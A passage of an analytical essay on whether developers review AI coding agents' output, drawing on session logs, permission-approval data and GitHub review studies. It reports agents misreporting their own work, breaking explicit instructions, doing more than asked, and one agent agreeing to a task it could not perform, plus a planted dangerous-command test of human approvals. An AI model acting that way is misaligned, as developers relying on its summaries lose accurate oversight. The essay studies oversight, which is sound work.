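Experiments can show whether people who read code catch its faults, because the researchers know where the faults are. They are much less useful for finding out whether people choose to read the code. Tang and colleagues told participants to check the code, and Pădurean and colleagues warned students to expect mistakes, whereas developers at work have to decide for themselves whether a change deserves that much attention.

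The amount of code was also small. Tang and colleagues used generated passages tens of lines long, and Khojah and colleagues used files that a reviewer could get through in ten minutes. Neither experiment asked participants to review a thousand-line diff with several more waiting. A high detection rate on a short file would be weak evidence of how well reviewers catch errors 900 lines into a long one.

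METR's study came closer to ordinary work, since the developers chose real tasks from their own projects. But they knew that METR was recording their screens, and they were paid by the hour, so they lost no pay by reading slowly. A more realistic test would place known faults in developers' usual work without telling them when to expect one, with safeguards to stop the faults from reaching users. It would also have to run for months, long enough for developers to become complacent.

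## What the logs of coding tools show

Coding agents log each session, and in 2026 researchers and tool makers published analyses covering hundreds of thousands of sessions. The logs show what developers do when nobody has set them a task or told them to look for mistakes, and they cover far more people than the experiments do. But they record what developers typed and clicked, so they offer only indirect evidence about what they read.

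### What a log contains

A log usually holds the user's prompts, the agent's replies, and the agent's actions, such as opening or editing a file or running a command. It also shows when the user interrupted the agent. The maker of the tool may store the user's permission settings and each click that approves an action. Researchers who can match a log to the project's history can work out which of the agent's lines reached a commit.

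None of these logs records where the user was looking, so a programmer who reads a diff for twenty minutes before committing it leaves the same log as one who spends that time away from the desk.

### Who wrote the committed lines

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions with coding tools from more than 700 public GitHub projects. The developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves each session alongside the code it produced, and had opted in to logging. The current version of the dataset runs from January to September 2026 and contains more than 229,000 prompts. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

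Entire takes snapshots of the project while the agent works. When the developer commits, Entire compares the snapshots with the committed files and calculates what share of the committed lines came from the agent. To learn what happened to the agent's other lines as well, Baumann and colleagues replayed its edits in order, tagged every line it had added, and checked which tagged lines were still in the commit.

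Agents wrote 55.3% of committed lines on average, but about two-thirds of sessions were at or near one extreme. In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the lines, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. In 25.0%, the user wrote every committed line and used the agent for other help, such as debugging or explaining code. The remaining 33.9% were "collaborative" sessions, in which both wrote committed lines.

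SWE-chat defines vibe coding by how much of the code the agent wrote, whereas Karpathy's definition depended on not reading the diff. Under SWE-chat's definition, a developer who reads all 500 lines of an agent's diff, finds nothing wrong and commits it is vibe coding. But someone who rewrites ten of the 500 lines and doesn't read the rest is not vibe coding, because the agent wrote only 98% of the result. "Agent-written sessions" is a more accurate name for the 41.1%.

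The table gives the main results for each kind of session. A scanner finding is a warning from a program that searches code for signs of security weaknesses.

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Agent-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Share of the agent's output that reached a commit | not applicable | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median minutes per 100 committed lines | 7.6 | 5.5 | 10.7 |
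| New scanner findings per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Agent-written sessions rose from under 20% of all sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression and found the trend statistically significant. Some of the rise may come from changes in who supplied the data. The number of projects grew from 205 in the April release to 707 in September, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Entire launched its tool publicly only on 10 February, and its own project still accounts for about 16% of all sessions, so the low February share may largely reflect how Entire's own engineers worked.

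The sample is also unusual. Its 589 users are early adopters of a tool that tracks what AI did to their code, and people who want such a record may be more careful than most developers or more enthusiastic about agents. They worked on public projects, so the figures don't cover private company code.

### Why people kept more of the agent's code

In agent-written sessions, 65.0% of the agent's lines reached a commit, compared with 55.9% in collaborative ones. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the agent may have done what the user wanted more often, or that the user may have looked at the code less closely.

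The definitions of agent-written and collaborative sessions could also produce some of the gap. When a user replaces more than a few of the agent's lines by hand, the session counts as collaborative and less of the agent's output survives. But hand replacement accounts for only a small part of the lost lines. Most were lost because users left them out of the commit altogether, as they did with 26.7% of the agent's output in agent-written sessions and 31.7% in collaborative ones.

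Leaving out some of the agent's lines suggests that the user made a choice, but not necessarily after reading them. A developer can run a new feature, dislike it and delete all its files without reading the code. The data also omit sessions in which the user rejected everything the agent wrote, because those sessions produce no commit.

A short session is poor evidence that nobody read the code. Agent-written sessions took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines. Reading 100 lines at 300 lines an hour takes 20 minutes, so these users seem to have had too little time to read what they committed. But Baumann and colleagues removed every pause of more than two minutes from the timings, and reading a long diff would cause such a pause. Developers may also have read the code after the session. Collaborative sessions, in which people wrote some of the code themselves, took even less time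 per line than agent-written ones.

Between the April and September releases, the share of all agent output that reached a commit rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better models, less scrutiny and a different mix of projects could each have contributed.

### What users objected to

In SWE-chat, Claude Code users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something had failed after about 46% of prompts. The rate was roughly the same in agent-written sessions as in the others. Users also interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, a turn being one prompt and the work that follows it.

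A language model sorted the prompts, and it agreed with human judges about whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, so the exact percentage of pushback is uncertain. Even a much lower percentage would mean that people who let agents write all their code were still paying some attention.

Users who pushed back may have been paying attention to the running program. Under the instructions for sorting prompts, "same error, try again" counts as pushback, and so does a report that a web page no longer loads. Karpathy was pushing back in this sense when he pasted error messages back without comment, though he read none of the code. In one example from the dataset, an agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing it was still broken. In another, the user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field. That suggests knowledge of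 the code, but the user could equally have known about the field from the service that supplied the data.

The most common specific request in SWE-chat was for help understanding existing code or behaviour, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for new code, so at least some users wanted to know how their programs worked. Developers might use an agent's explanation to help them read the code or as a substitute for reading it.

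*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what people objected to. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Of these sessions, 5,785 come from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two datasets overlap. The other 14,789 are chat histories that developers saved to public projects with a tool called SpecStory, most of them from agents inside code editors.

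A language model picked out episodes in which the developer visibly objected to what the agent had done, and a second pass threw out those that the conversation did not support. This left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. An episode could have more than one label:

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
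| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Code was faulty | 17.82% |
| Agent misunderstood the project | 11.56% |
| Agent did more than it was asked to | 10.20% |
| Agent's commands were malformed | 2.87% |

Developers could have noticed many of these problems without opening a file. One agent kept asking for confirmation after the user had told it to stop, which was obvious from the chat. Another built a page that scrolled forever when the developer wanted numbered pages, which anyone using it would see. Reading the code is most likely to help with faulty code, but that category makes up less than a fifth of the episodes, and a crash or failed test can also expose the fault.

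Faulty code also came up more often in code editors (22.89% of episodes) than in terminals (8.49%). Terminal users may have looked at less of the code, because an editor shows the code while a terminal mostly shows a conversation with the agent. The comparison can't confirm this, because the editor sessions go back to 2024, when models made more coding mistakes, and the two groups may have had different kinds of work.

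Misreporting is especially dangerous for someone who doesn't read the code, because she depends on the agent's summary of what it did. Tang and colleagues found that objections of all kinds became less frequent over time, but misreporting and broken instructions made up a growing share of them. The log showed a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes, and in 91.49% of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly.

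The study's percentages describe only the problems that people complained about in the chat. They exclude cases in which a developer silently rejected the output or fixed the code by hand, as well as faults that nobody noticed, so they don't show how many problems people caught.

### Security warnings in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, an automated security scanner, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new findings. Agent-written commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 for human-only commits.

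Semgrep matches code against known patterns, and a match is not a confirmed vulnerability, since the code may be somewhere no attacker can reach. A third of the new findings across all commits came from a single rule, which flags automated build steps that refer to an outside tool by a version label the tool's owner can later attach to different code. That becomes dangerous if someone takes over the outside tool, but it isn't a flaw in the program the developer was writing. Other findings were potentially more direct risks, including ways for an attacker to run commands on the machine or tamper with a database query.

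Commit size may also partly explain the rates. The overall rate was 0.13, barely above the rate for human-only commits. If that rate was calculated across all lines combined, agent-written commits contained at most about 6% of the lines, even though agent-written sessions were 41.1% of the total, so the other commits must have been much larger. Large commits may include copied libraries or data files, which would lower the number of findings per line even if the code people wrote was no safer.

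Collaborative commits had a rate of 0.15, close to the human-only rate, although agents wrote many of those lines. Agent authorship alone therefore doesn't explain the gap very well. Developers who work on the code themselves may notice weaknesses in the agent's part, which would favour reading the code. They may also be working on different kinds of program, and the scanner results can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

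### Auto-approve and interruptions

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default. These requests give users a chance to read an edit before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned the requests off, using full auto-approve, in about 20% of sessions, and that users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

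The most experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight can be effective without approving every action, as long as people are in a position to intervene when it matters.

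The pattern fits that account, but a simpler mechanism would also produce it. A user who must approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once she turns on auto-approve, interrupting becomes the main way to stop the agent before it finishes, so interruptions should rise even if she watches no more closely. Anthropic also says that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

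People's reasons for interrupting the agent have little to do with inspecting code. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and some of those corrections may have come from reading the agent's edits. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%), or had changed their minds about the requirements (5%).

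Some users in SWE-chat interrupted the agent before there was any new code to read. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and ask to start work, although this action makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. Interruption and pushback rates in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable through 2026, while the share of agent-written sessions more than doubled. If developers were replacing line-by-line checking with closer supervision of the agent, one might expect them to intervene more often as agents wrote more of the code.

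Default settings explain part of the rise in auto-approve. Someone who dislikes approval requests still gets them on the first day and may take weeks to find the setting that turns them off. Anthropic acknowledges this, but also sees the gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust".

The comparison is also between different people. The auto-approve figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions by then, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start, and people who distrusted the tool may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

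Whether a developer uses auto-approve is therefore weak evidence of whether they read the code. A developer can let the agent run for an hour and then go through the finished diff line by line, which may well be easier than judging thirty separate edits out of context. Another can keep every approval request switched on and accept them all without reading the edits.

### Approvals that people click through

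Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests concern safe, routine actions, so a high approval rate is expected, but Anthropic considers 97% high enough to suggest that many users approve by reflex. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely. About 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

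The company also tested whether people noticed a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the company was measuring. Partway through the session, the company changed one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

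This is close to the test that the experiments on reading code lacked, one with a planted fault and no warning. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with complacency, although testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command could not harm anything of their own. Judging a one-line command is a different task from reading a diff, but if people miss danger in a single line that they have to approve, it would be unwise to assume that they read longer edits before approving them.

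Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests in its product with an automated check. Willison accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. He wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claim that the new mode resists instructions planted by outsiders.

The change took effect on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, except where users or administrators had already set a different default. Later figures for auto-approve will include users who never changed their settings, so researchers will no longer be able to treat auto-approve as a sign of a user's trust.

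People paid much more attention to plans than to individual actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the decisions in each session. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as what code to write.

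Each prompt led to an average of about ten agent actions. Users whom the model rated as experts in the task got about twelve actions per prompt and novices about five, so the people best equipped to judge the work also delegated more of it at a time. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used or discarded the code. Users who leave coding decisions to an agent may still check them afterwards, but in these logs people exercised the most judgement over the plan, and a plan can look sensible even if the resulting code is wrong.

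### How much code the heaviest users generate

Cursor also reports that the median pull request from users of its editor more than doubled in size after the first week of January 2026. Among its most engaged users, 86.6% had started a conversation with one agent while another was still running, compared with 25.2% of users ranked between the middle and the top tenth for engagement. Someone running two agents can read one agent's output while the other works, but has less time for each.

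Cursor's data don't establish that developers stopped reading code, though some readers have taken them as direct evidence of it. A developer can let an agent make a commit and then read it in the pull request. The technology writer Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse* that the share of developers who let agents create commits without a manual step had risen from 10% to around 40% in a month. He described the 40% as developers who "no longer personally check the code". His heading also presents the figure as a share of changes instead of developers, which matters because a small number of heavy users could account for a large share of changes.

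The volume of code is more informative. According to the same article, the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines a week with the tool. Reading all of it at 300 lines an hour would take two hours and twenty minutes, so an ordinary user has time to do so. A user at the 90th percentile generates about 9,000 lines a week, which would take 30 hours to read. The top 1% generate 30,000 to 40,000 lines, or between 100 and 133 hours of reading.

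Those users probably don't keep every line. If they keep 59.4%, as developers in SWE-chat did, the top 1% still commit about 18,000 to 24,000 lines a week. To read them all in a 40-hour week, they would have to read 450 to 600 lines an hour, with no time left for other work, even writing prompts.

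## Who reviews agent-written changes in public repositories

When agent-written code reaches a public project through a pull request, GitHub records who commented on, approved and merged it. Researchers can use these records to count reviews across thousands of projects, but they first have to identify which pull requests came from agents.

### How researchers identify agent-written pull requests

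Some agents, such as Cognition's Devin, open pull requests from their own accounts. Others work through the user's account but leave a mark. OpenAI's Codex typically puts its changes on a branch (a separate line of work that waits to be merged) whose name starts with "codex/". Claude Code can add a line that names Claude as co-author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used marks like these to find 9,428 agent-written pull requests in 489 popular Python projects.

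Plenty of agent-written code carries no mark. A developer can have an agent edit files locally and then commit them herself, and some projects combine all the commits in a pull request when they merge it, which can erase the co-author line. Bodkin and colleagues found marks on 17% of pull requests in open-source AI projects in the second quarter of 2026, and they treat that figure as a minimum. Branch names can also mislead, because a person could have chosen them. Among pull requests identified by branch name alone, the researchers found further evidence of an agent for 95% of the "codex/" branches but only 42% of the "claude/" ones.

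Much of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 projects, up to 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). The dataset includes comments, review verdicts and diffs for only 33,596 of these pull requests, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. A star is a GitHub user's bookmark and a rough sign of popularity.

The subset's agent-written pull requests date only from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) attributes 21,799 of them, or 65%, to Codex. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) dates OpenAI's release of Codex to 16 May 2025, so most of the evidence comes from the first eleven weeks of one product. Only 459 of the pull requests come from Claude Code.

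### What the 61% figure counts

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the AIDev subset to study who responds to agent-written pull requests. Of the 33,596 pull requests, 20,621 (61.4%) had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a review, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI systems, 10.1% only by people, and 31.1% by both. People therefore helped review 15.9% of all the agent-written pull requests.

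Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed only if it had a comment, so a silent approval counted as no review. They may also have missed some written reviews. Their total of 39,122 comments exactly matches the number of records in AIDev's table of general discussion comments, so they apparently left out two other tables, which hold 28,875 review verdicts, such as approvals, and 19,450 comments on particular lines of code. If so, a pull request that a colleague commented on line by line and then approved could still be among the 61.4% counted as unreviewed.

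The count could also overstate human review, because it seems to include comments from the person who prompted the agent, who is in effect the author. The figures therefore measure who joined the discussion rather than review coverage. They also include unmerged pull requests, which add no code to the project whether or not anyone reads them.

### Agent-written and human-written changes in the same projects

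Duma and colleagues compared agent-written pull requests with human-written ones in projects that had both, because a figure for agent-written pull requests means little on its own. They removed 1,044 (almost one in six) of the 6,618 supposedly human-written pull requests in the AIDev sample because bots or AI agents had created them.

The table below converts their results into shares of all pull requests in each group. The last row gives the share of human comments that were commands to an AI agent.

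| | All agent-written | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Commands to an agent, as share of human comments | 28.4% | 25.9% | 1.6% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing 30% of agent-written pull requests (2,896 of 9,616) and 31% of human-written ones (1,718 of 5,574). Agent-written changes were slightly more likely to have a recorded review. The low headline figure comes mostly from the other projects. Subtracting the shared projects from the total leaves 23,980 agent-written pull requests, and people took part in reviewing only 10% of them.

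About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests told an agent to do something, such as fix a failed style check. Duma and colleagues call this steering. A reviewer might give such a command after reading the code closely, or after seeing only that a test had failed.

Excluding commands to agents and other automated tools, people wrote about 40% fewer comments per pull request on agent-written changes than on human-written ones (0.43 versus 0.74), although they joined in just as often. These counts include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), which the researchers tried to separate from technical comments but could not do so consistently.

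### Why a missing review does not mean unread code

A developer who runs a project alone has no colleague to review her agent's changes and no reason to write herself a comment, so her pull requests will have no recorded review even if she read every diff before merging. Duma and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers, who look after a project and decide what to merge, may inspect changes without recording it.

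One-person and small-team projects could explain much of the difference between the 10% and 30% rates. The first AIDev paper drew its human-written sample from projects with at least 500 stars, while the agent-written subset includes projects with just over 100. The projects that appear in both are therefore probably more popular on average and more likely to have several maintainers. Star counts don't measure team size, though, and Duma and colleagues did not compare projects by that measure.

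Bodkin and colleagues avoided one of these problems by counting formal reviews, including approvals without comments. They studied merged pull requests in 2,135 projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. In June 2026, someone other than the author had reviewed 71.2% of pull requests with signs of AI use and 78.8% of the others. When they averaged the rates across projects, giving more weight to projects with more active contributors, the figures were 78.1% and 78.2%. Projects that merge many AI-assisted changes per contributor seem to account for the original gap.

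These rates exclude 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. Without those accounts, review coverage was 77% both in early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, and in June 2026. With them included, coverage fell from 76% to 68% over the same period. The 42 accounts' share of merged pull requests more than tripled, to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, and by June people reviewed a fifth of those accounts' merged pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues defined this group by volume alone and did not establish how much of its code came from AI.

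The number of comments per line fell much more sharply than coverage. Reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024. By June 2026 they wrote 1.82 on pull requests with no signs of AI use and 1.44 on those with signs. Much of the fall came from pull requests getting larger. Based on the monthly totals, the average reviewed pull request without signs of AI use grew from 366 lines to 603, while its average number of comments fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. Those with signs of AI use averaged 772 lines and also received about 1.1 comments each.

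Reviewers were therefore writing slightly less about changes that had grown by almost two-thirds. This would be expected if they spent about the same time on each review, but comments are a poor measure of reading time. The line counts also include generated files and code copied from elsewhere.

### Studies that find more human effort

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that agent-written changes take more reviewing. They analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular blocks of changed code in 300 projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Conversations that a person began lasted 11.8% more rounds if an agent had written the code.

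The difference is small in absolute terms. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase brings the average to about 1.97, or one extra comment in every five conversations. The count includes replies from agents, which appeared in about two-thirds of these conversations, so people may have written no more than usual.

Some of the extra rounds had little to do with the code's quality. In one example, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then explained that it could not create pull requests. The conversation ran to 16 turns and ended with the reviewer complaining that the agent should have said so before agreeing.

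Zhong and colleagues also found that people asked fewer questions about agent-written code. Comments seeking to understand a change made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. Suggestions that neither asked a question nor pointed out a weakness rose from 11.7% to 32.6%. This shift from questions to instructions resembles the steering that Duma and colleagues found.

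The study covers only changes that received a comment, so it cannot show how many received none. Agent-written changes can be less likely to start a discussion but lead to longer ones when they do. Zhong and colleagues also judged authorship by the account that opened the pull request, so code that a person generated with Codex and submitted from their own account would count as human-written.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with the same number of merged human-written ones. The agent-written changes received more comments on average (2.24 compared with 1.54) but were merged sooner, though the researchers considered both differences negligible in size. The median was one comment in both groups, so a few heavily discussed pull requests, including one with 90 comments, raised the average.

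The comparison covers only merged pull requests, which probably makes agent-written work look easier to review than it is. Maintainers rejected 2,135 of the 9,428 agent-written pull requests in the larger dataset, and the comparison omits the time they spent checking and rejecting them.

*Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,953 agent-written pull requests by 1,719 people from AIDev. It divides the people into two halves by how many commits they made per year since joining GitHub. Pull requests from the less active half received 4.5 times as many review comments, stayed open 5.2 times as long, and had a 31% lower acceptance rate. They also contained about twice as many commits and changed almost 50% more files.

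Asdaque and colleagues use "vibe coding" in their title for work in which a person directs an agent and validates its code, which is nearly the opposite of what Karpathy meant. They counted everyone who submitted agent-written pull requests from an apparently personal account as a vibe coder, without measuring whether those people had validated the code.

The large ratios compare small numbers. For routine maintenance, the less active group received an average of 0.86 review comments per pull request and the more active group 0.13, so many changes in both groups must have received none. Dividing contributors by activity may also separate insiders from outsiders. A maintainer who makes hundreds of commits a year can often merge her own changes, while an occasional contributor has to wait for someone else. That would produce longer waits and more comments for occasional contributors even if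 both groups had read their own code equally carefully.

Asdaque and colleagues read the 15 most heavily reviewed feature requests from the less active group to see what had gone wrong. In one, for the error-tracking company Sentry, the contributor struggled to make a user-feedback feature follow the project's existing rules on private data. An agent can write a working feature without knowing such rules, and a contributor new to the project may not know them either, in which case the reviewer has to supply that knowledge.

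### Whether agent, task and project explain the disagreement

Review differs greatly from one agent to another. In the table below, the number of pull requests comes from AIDev's detailed subset, and the other columns come from the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied. The last column uses Cliff's delta to compare the number of comments on merged agent-written and human-written pull requests. A value of 0.37 means that, in a random pair with one of each, the probability that the agent-written pull request has more comments is 37 percentage points higher than the probability that it has fewer. A negative value means that agent-written pull requests tend to have fewer comments.

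| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev subset | Share merged | Comments compared with human-written changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 90% | −0.15 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 69% | 0.28 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 38% | 0.37 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 54% | 0.24 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 76% | 0.05 (not significant) |

A study will tend to find little discussion if most of its pull requests come from Codex, and a lot if more of them come from Devin or Copilot. When Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared the agents, the difference in comments between Codex and Devin was far larger than the overall difference between agents and people.

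These differences may come from where people supervise each agent. A maintainer can assign a reported problem to Copilot, which writes a change and opens the pull request itself, so later corrections appear there as comments. Another developer might correct an agent on her own machine and open a pull request only when she is satisfied. Her corrections don't appear in the pull request, so it will have fewer comments even if she read the code more closely.

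The broad type of task explains less than one might expect about how quickly agents' pull requests merge. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) sorts the AIDev pull requests by purpose. New features made up 46% of Codex's pull requests and 39% of Devin's, while documentation made up 12% of Codex's and 13% of Devin's. Documentation was too small a share of Codex's changes to explain why they merged quickly, evidently. But these categories are coarse, and a new feature may be a single button or an entire payment system.

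Task type affects whether maintainers accept a change. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found consistently high merge rates for small, well-defined jobs such as updates to automated build steps, and lower or less stable rates for adding language-model features to a program. The difference that Asdaque and colleagues found between more and less active contributors still persisted within most of the 11 task types they compared. It was statistically significant in six types for the number of review comments and in ten for waiting time.

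The project matters at least as much as the agent. Human participation in the review of agent-written changes was three times as high in the shared projects as in the rest of AIDev, and the coverage gap in Bodkin and colleagues' data disappeared when they averaged across projects. None of these studies controlled for agent, task, project and the contributor's role at the same time, so it is not yet known how much of their disagreement each factor explains. The studies agree fairly well that multi-person projects review agent-written changes about as often as other changes, and that a larger share of what people write to an agent is instruction.

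### More submissions than maintainers can read

The number of submissions may matter more to a maintainer than how each one compares with human work. In the AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, pull requests rose from 72,290 in the first quarter of 2024 to 285,088 in the second quarter of 2026. The number of active projects also rose, from 465 to 1,152, so the average project received about 60% more pull requests.

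Maintainers merged a shrinking share of pull requests. In early 2024, they merged 75% within eight weeks. The share was still 72% in the last quarter of 2025, then fell to 64% and 57% in the next two quarters. Maintainers may have become stricter, contributors may have sent more poor or duplicate changes, or more submissions may have sat in a queue that nobody had time to clear. Newly active projects may also have accepted fewer changes from the start.

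Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, use the term "reviewability debt" for the explanation and checking that a contributor leaves to the reviewer. They surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Respondents generally did not reject a change just because AI had written it. They wanted it to have a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and evidence beyond passing automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. A maintainer can check most of these conditions before reading the code, which helps her decide where to spend her time.

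Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. Other projects restrict or refuse AI-generated contributions, citing doubts about the code's origin, its quality or who would be accountable for it.

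A ban could save maintainers the most time, but it is hard to enforce because so much agent-written code is unlabeled. A contributor who wants to hide her use of AI can commit the code herself. Disclosure rules also depend on honesty, and they do not reduce the number of submissions, though they can help a maintainer decide which ones to read first. Policies that hold the contributor responsible for understanding and validating the code are meant to restore the author's own check. A maintainer can partly test that understanding by asking why the change works as it does, although the contributor can pass the question to the agent.

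There is little evidence on how well any of these rules work. Rahman and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found more disclosure of AI use and fuller discussion during review in projects with explicit policies. That is encouraging, but projects willing to write a policy may also have more engaged maintainers, which could explain the difference. The finding also doesn't show that maintainers spent less time on poor submissions, which many of them wanted from a policy.

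Newcomers may bear much of the burden. In a study of 294 projects, also cited by Rahman and colleagues, Afroz and colleagues found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than they estimated it would otherwise have been. Some of those contributors may have sent careless agent-written changes, but others may have done careful work and had no track record to set them apart. Open-source projects find future maintainers among such people, so turning them away to protect current reviewers may leave a project with fewer reviewers later.

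## Review inside companies as output grew

Company records can show which developers used an AI tool in a given month, what each produced and who reviewed it, so researchers can follow the same developers from before coding agents arrived until agents wrote most of their code. The fullest such record comes from a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output.

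### A target of twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company with several hundred engineers that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In an email, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for Cursor and later Claude Code, and set no limit on their use. The paper therefore treats its results as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

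The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, ten months after the email. More developers were also contributing by then, so the company's total volume was 3.1 times as high. The share of pull requests the company labelled as AI-created rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

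The extra pull requests at this company seem to have contained real work that somebody would need to check. Engineers who know that management is counting pull requests can split their work into smaller ones, which gives reviewers more to approve without adding code to read. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers also worked only about one more day a month. Judging by their titles, pull requests for bug fixes and new features increased faster than those for routine maintenance, though titles are an imperfect guide because AI tools write them more uniformly than people do.

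### How the study estimates AI's effect on output

The company's output could have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, so He and colleagues compared developers with one another, using a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose Ana starts using AI in September and her monthly output rises from 20 pull requests to 26. Ben doesn't use AI, and his output rises from 20 to 22 over the same period, perhaps because a product launch is keeping everyone busy. Subtracting Ben's rise from Ana's gives an estimated AI effect of four pull requests a month.

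The design is "staggered" when people start at different times. Some developers at the company took up Cursor well before the email, while most started with Claude Code in the months after it. He and colleagues based their estimates on the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, of whom 113 never used either tool according to the logs. They counted time from each developer's own first use of AI, not from the date of the email. Their preferred model has this form:

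log(pull requests by developer i in month t) = aᵢ + mₜ + β × AIᵢₜ + error

The term aᵢ is the developer's usual level of output, and mₜ captures anything that affected everyone in that month, such as a holiday or the target itself. AIᵢₜ is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues estimated β at 0.201, which corresponds to about 22% more pull requests. When they then allowed the effect to grow with use, they found that output rose by about 12% once a developer started using AI and was 46% higher at the levels of use reached in April 2026.

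The method works only if, without AI, Ana's output would have changed in the same way as Ben's. Developers' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which supports that assumption. But a developer who decided to work harder in the same month that she started using AI would still distort the estimate. Two stricter methods compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI. They gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level. AI probably raised output at this company, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

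The company's review figures rest on a weaker comparison. He and colleagues studied only one company with one review process, so they could describe how review changed but had no second company to compare it with. But they found that after developers adopted AI, their own approvals without comments rose faster than their reviews with comments, which makes it less likely that the change in review coincided with AI adoption by chance.

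### Who reviewed the extra changes

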